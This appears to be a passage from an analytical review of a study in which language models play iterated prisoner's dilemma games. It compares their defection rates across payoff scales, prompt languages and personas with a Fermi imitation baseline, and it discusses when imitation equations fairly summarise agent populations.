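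In a finite population, where chance also matters, the Fermi rule gives a different prediction because larger payoffs act like a larger β. The baseline has 100 players, β = 0.1 and four strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, and win-stay-lose-shift. Players make the wrong move 5 per cent of the time. Mutations are so rare that a new strategy either takes over or dies out before another appears. The population therefore nearly always uses a single strategy, and the model predicts the share of time it spends using each one.

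The payoffs are penalties: each player receives 2 if both cooperate and 6 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector receives 0 and its partner receives 10. Ignoring mistakes, a single defector among players who always cooperate receives a penalty about 2 points per round lower than theirs at the original scale.

| Payoff factor | Gap per round | Chance that a cooperator copies the defector |
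|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 50.05% |
| 1 | 2 | 55% |
| 10 | 20 | 88% |
| 100 | 200 | Nearly 100% |

When payoffs are smallest, the probability of copying is close to one half, so the population plays each of the four strategies about a quarter of the time. As payoffs grow, chance matters less and defectors nearly always take over.

### Five models at ten payoff scales

The researchers had each of five models play against a copy of itself in 2,000 ten-round games. They labelled each agent's moves in each game with whichever of the four strategies they most resembled. The table compares the share labelled "always defect" with the baseline's prediction.

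| | Payoffs × 0.01 | × 1 | × 10 | × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermi baseline | 27% | 61% | 97% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44% | 41% | 45% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 46% | 28% | 24% | 18% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13% | 4% | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3 235B | 49% | 55% | 50% | 52% |
| Grok 4.20 | 67% | 11% | 8% | 9% |

Averaged over the models, the defection share fell from 44 to 28 per cent between the smallest and largest scales, whereas the baseline predicted a rise. GPT and Grok account for most of this fall. Claude and Qwen hardly changed, and Gemini fluctuated but ended slightly higher. The baseline predicted more defection at the largest scale than at the smallest under all 80 tested combinations of population size, β and error rate.

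The labels are rough, especially for tit-for-tat and win-stay, lose-shift, where about 95 per cent or more of the labelled games match none of the four strategies exactly. But the fall in defection doesn't depend on the labels. With a sixth model included, the share of agents that never cooperated in a game fell from 21.3 to 8.9 per cent.

The researchers also point to two similarities between the models and the baseline, but both are weak. First, variety is greatest at small payoffs, but in the baseline "variety" means that strategies are about equally common, while for the language models it means that the models differ from one another. Those differences barely shrink as payoffs grow, with cooperation rates spanning 52 percentage points at the smallest scale and 46 at the largest. Second, changing the scale shifts behaviour between conditional cooperation and constant defection. In the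 language models' games, though, about half of the fall in "always defect" went to "always cooperate", a strategy that disappears from the baseline at large payoffs.

The researchers are right to call the comparison a contrast and not a test, because the baseline and the games involve different processes. Strategies replace one another in the baseline, but no agent in the games could adopt the strategy of a more successful player from another game, and every game started afresh. This mismatch does not rule out payoff-biased copying among agents that can see what others earn.

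It does show that payoffs can affect agents in a way that the equation leaves out. Grok's cooperation in the first round varied by 76 percentage points across the payoff scales, more than the 62 points in later rounds. Nobody has earned anything or made a move before the first round, so neither copying nor reciprocity can explain this. Grok must have responded to the numbers in the prompt. Number format alone does not seem to cause such effects, at least for Gemini. Adding a third decimal place changed its cooperation by about 1 percentage point, while raising the payoff factor from 0.1 to 1 changed it by about 10 points.

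### Language and persona

The effect of payoff scale also depended on the language of the prompt.

| Model and language | Cooperation at × 0.01 | Cooperation at × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok, English | 14% | 100% |
| Grok, Chinese | 39% | 66% |
| GPT, English | 45% | 76% |
| GPT, French | 75% | 74% |

Differences between models in how they responded to language account for 17.0 per cent of the variance in cooperation across conditions, compared with 5.8 per cent for the overall effect of payoff scale. An imitation equation with only payoffs and strategy shares has no term for language. The causes may not be purely linguistic, because the Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but tell the agent to maximise its reward. The most cooperative language also differed between models, so the drift towards defection among GPT-4o agents with Hindi strategies may not occur with other models.

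Each agent's prompt also labelled it "cooperative" or "selfish". At the two smallest scales, Claude agents labelled selfish cooperated 22 percentage points more than those labelled cooperative, but at larger scales they cooperated 21 points less. Gemini's behaviour reversed in the same way. Qwen cooperated 80 per cent of the time when labelled selfish and 7 per cent when labelled cooperative. The researchers suggest that the prompt's criminal interrogation story leaves unclear whether being cooperative means helping one's partner or the authorities.

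These personas also complicate the study's finding that agents respond more to their own last move than to their partner's. For Qwen, having cooperated in the last round raised the chance of cooperating by 75 percentage points, while a partner's cooperation lowered it by about 10. Suppose that every Qwen agent cooperated at random, half of them 80 per cent of the time and half 7 per cent. Agents that had just cooperated would mostly come from the more cooperative half, so they would be about 54 points more likely to cooperate next, even though no agent responded to its own last move. Much of Qwen's apparent persistence may therefore come from pooling agents with different personas.

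### When the equation is a fair summary

An imitation equation can describe a population reasonably well when users or a program replace low-earning agents with copies of high-earning ones. The copies must behave much like the originals and play enough games for their earnings to reflect their strategy. The replicator equation also requires a large, well-mixed population and a chance of copying that rises in proportion to the payoff gap. These conditions could roughly hold when users choose between assistants.

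An imitation equation misleads when agents respond mainly to what others did or to the wording of the prompt. The error may not show up in average cooperation until the payoffs change.

Two hypothetical well-mixed populations have the payoffs of 7, 10 and 0 from the lattice experiments. In the first, each agent cooperates with probability 0.15 plus half the share of others who cooperated in the last round. In the second, agents choose at random 31 per cent of the time and otherwise apply the Fermi rule with β = 1 to average payoffs. Both populations settle at 30 per cent cooperation. A sponsor then either pays cooperators an extra 2 per meeting or replaces a fifth of the agents with programs that always cooperate.

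| Population | Before | With the bonus | With the programs (remaining agents only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reciprocators | 30% | 30% | 42% |
| Imitators | 30% | 58% | 32% |

The bonus makes cooperators earn more than defectors as long as fewer than two thirds of the population cooperate, so imitators switch to cooperation. Reciprocators ignore the bonus because nobody's moves have changed. They do respond to the programs, but imitators barely do, because having more cooperators around also makes defection more profitable. A sponsor who fitted an imitation equation to the reciprocators' 30 per cent would wrongly expect the bonus to nearly double cooperation, when it would have no effect.

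Announcing the bonus in the prompt could itself change language-model agents' moves, as the payoff scale did in Grok's first round. An experimenter could run populations with and without the bonus, both where agents see others' earnings and where they see only others' moves. A difference in first moves between populations with and without the bonus would show the effect of the announcement. If the bonus then raised cooperation further only where agents could see others' earnings, that would be evidence of copying, or of predictions based on those earnings.
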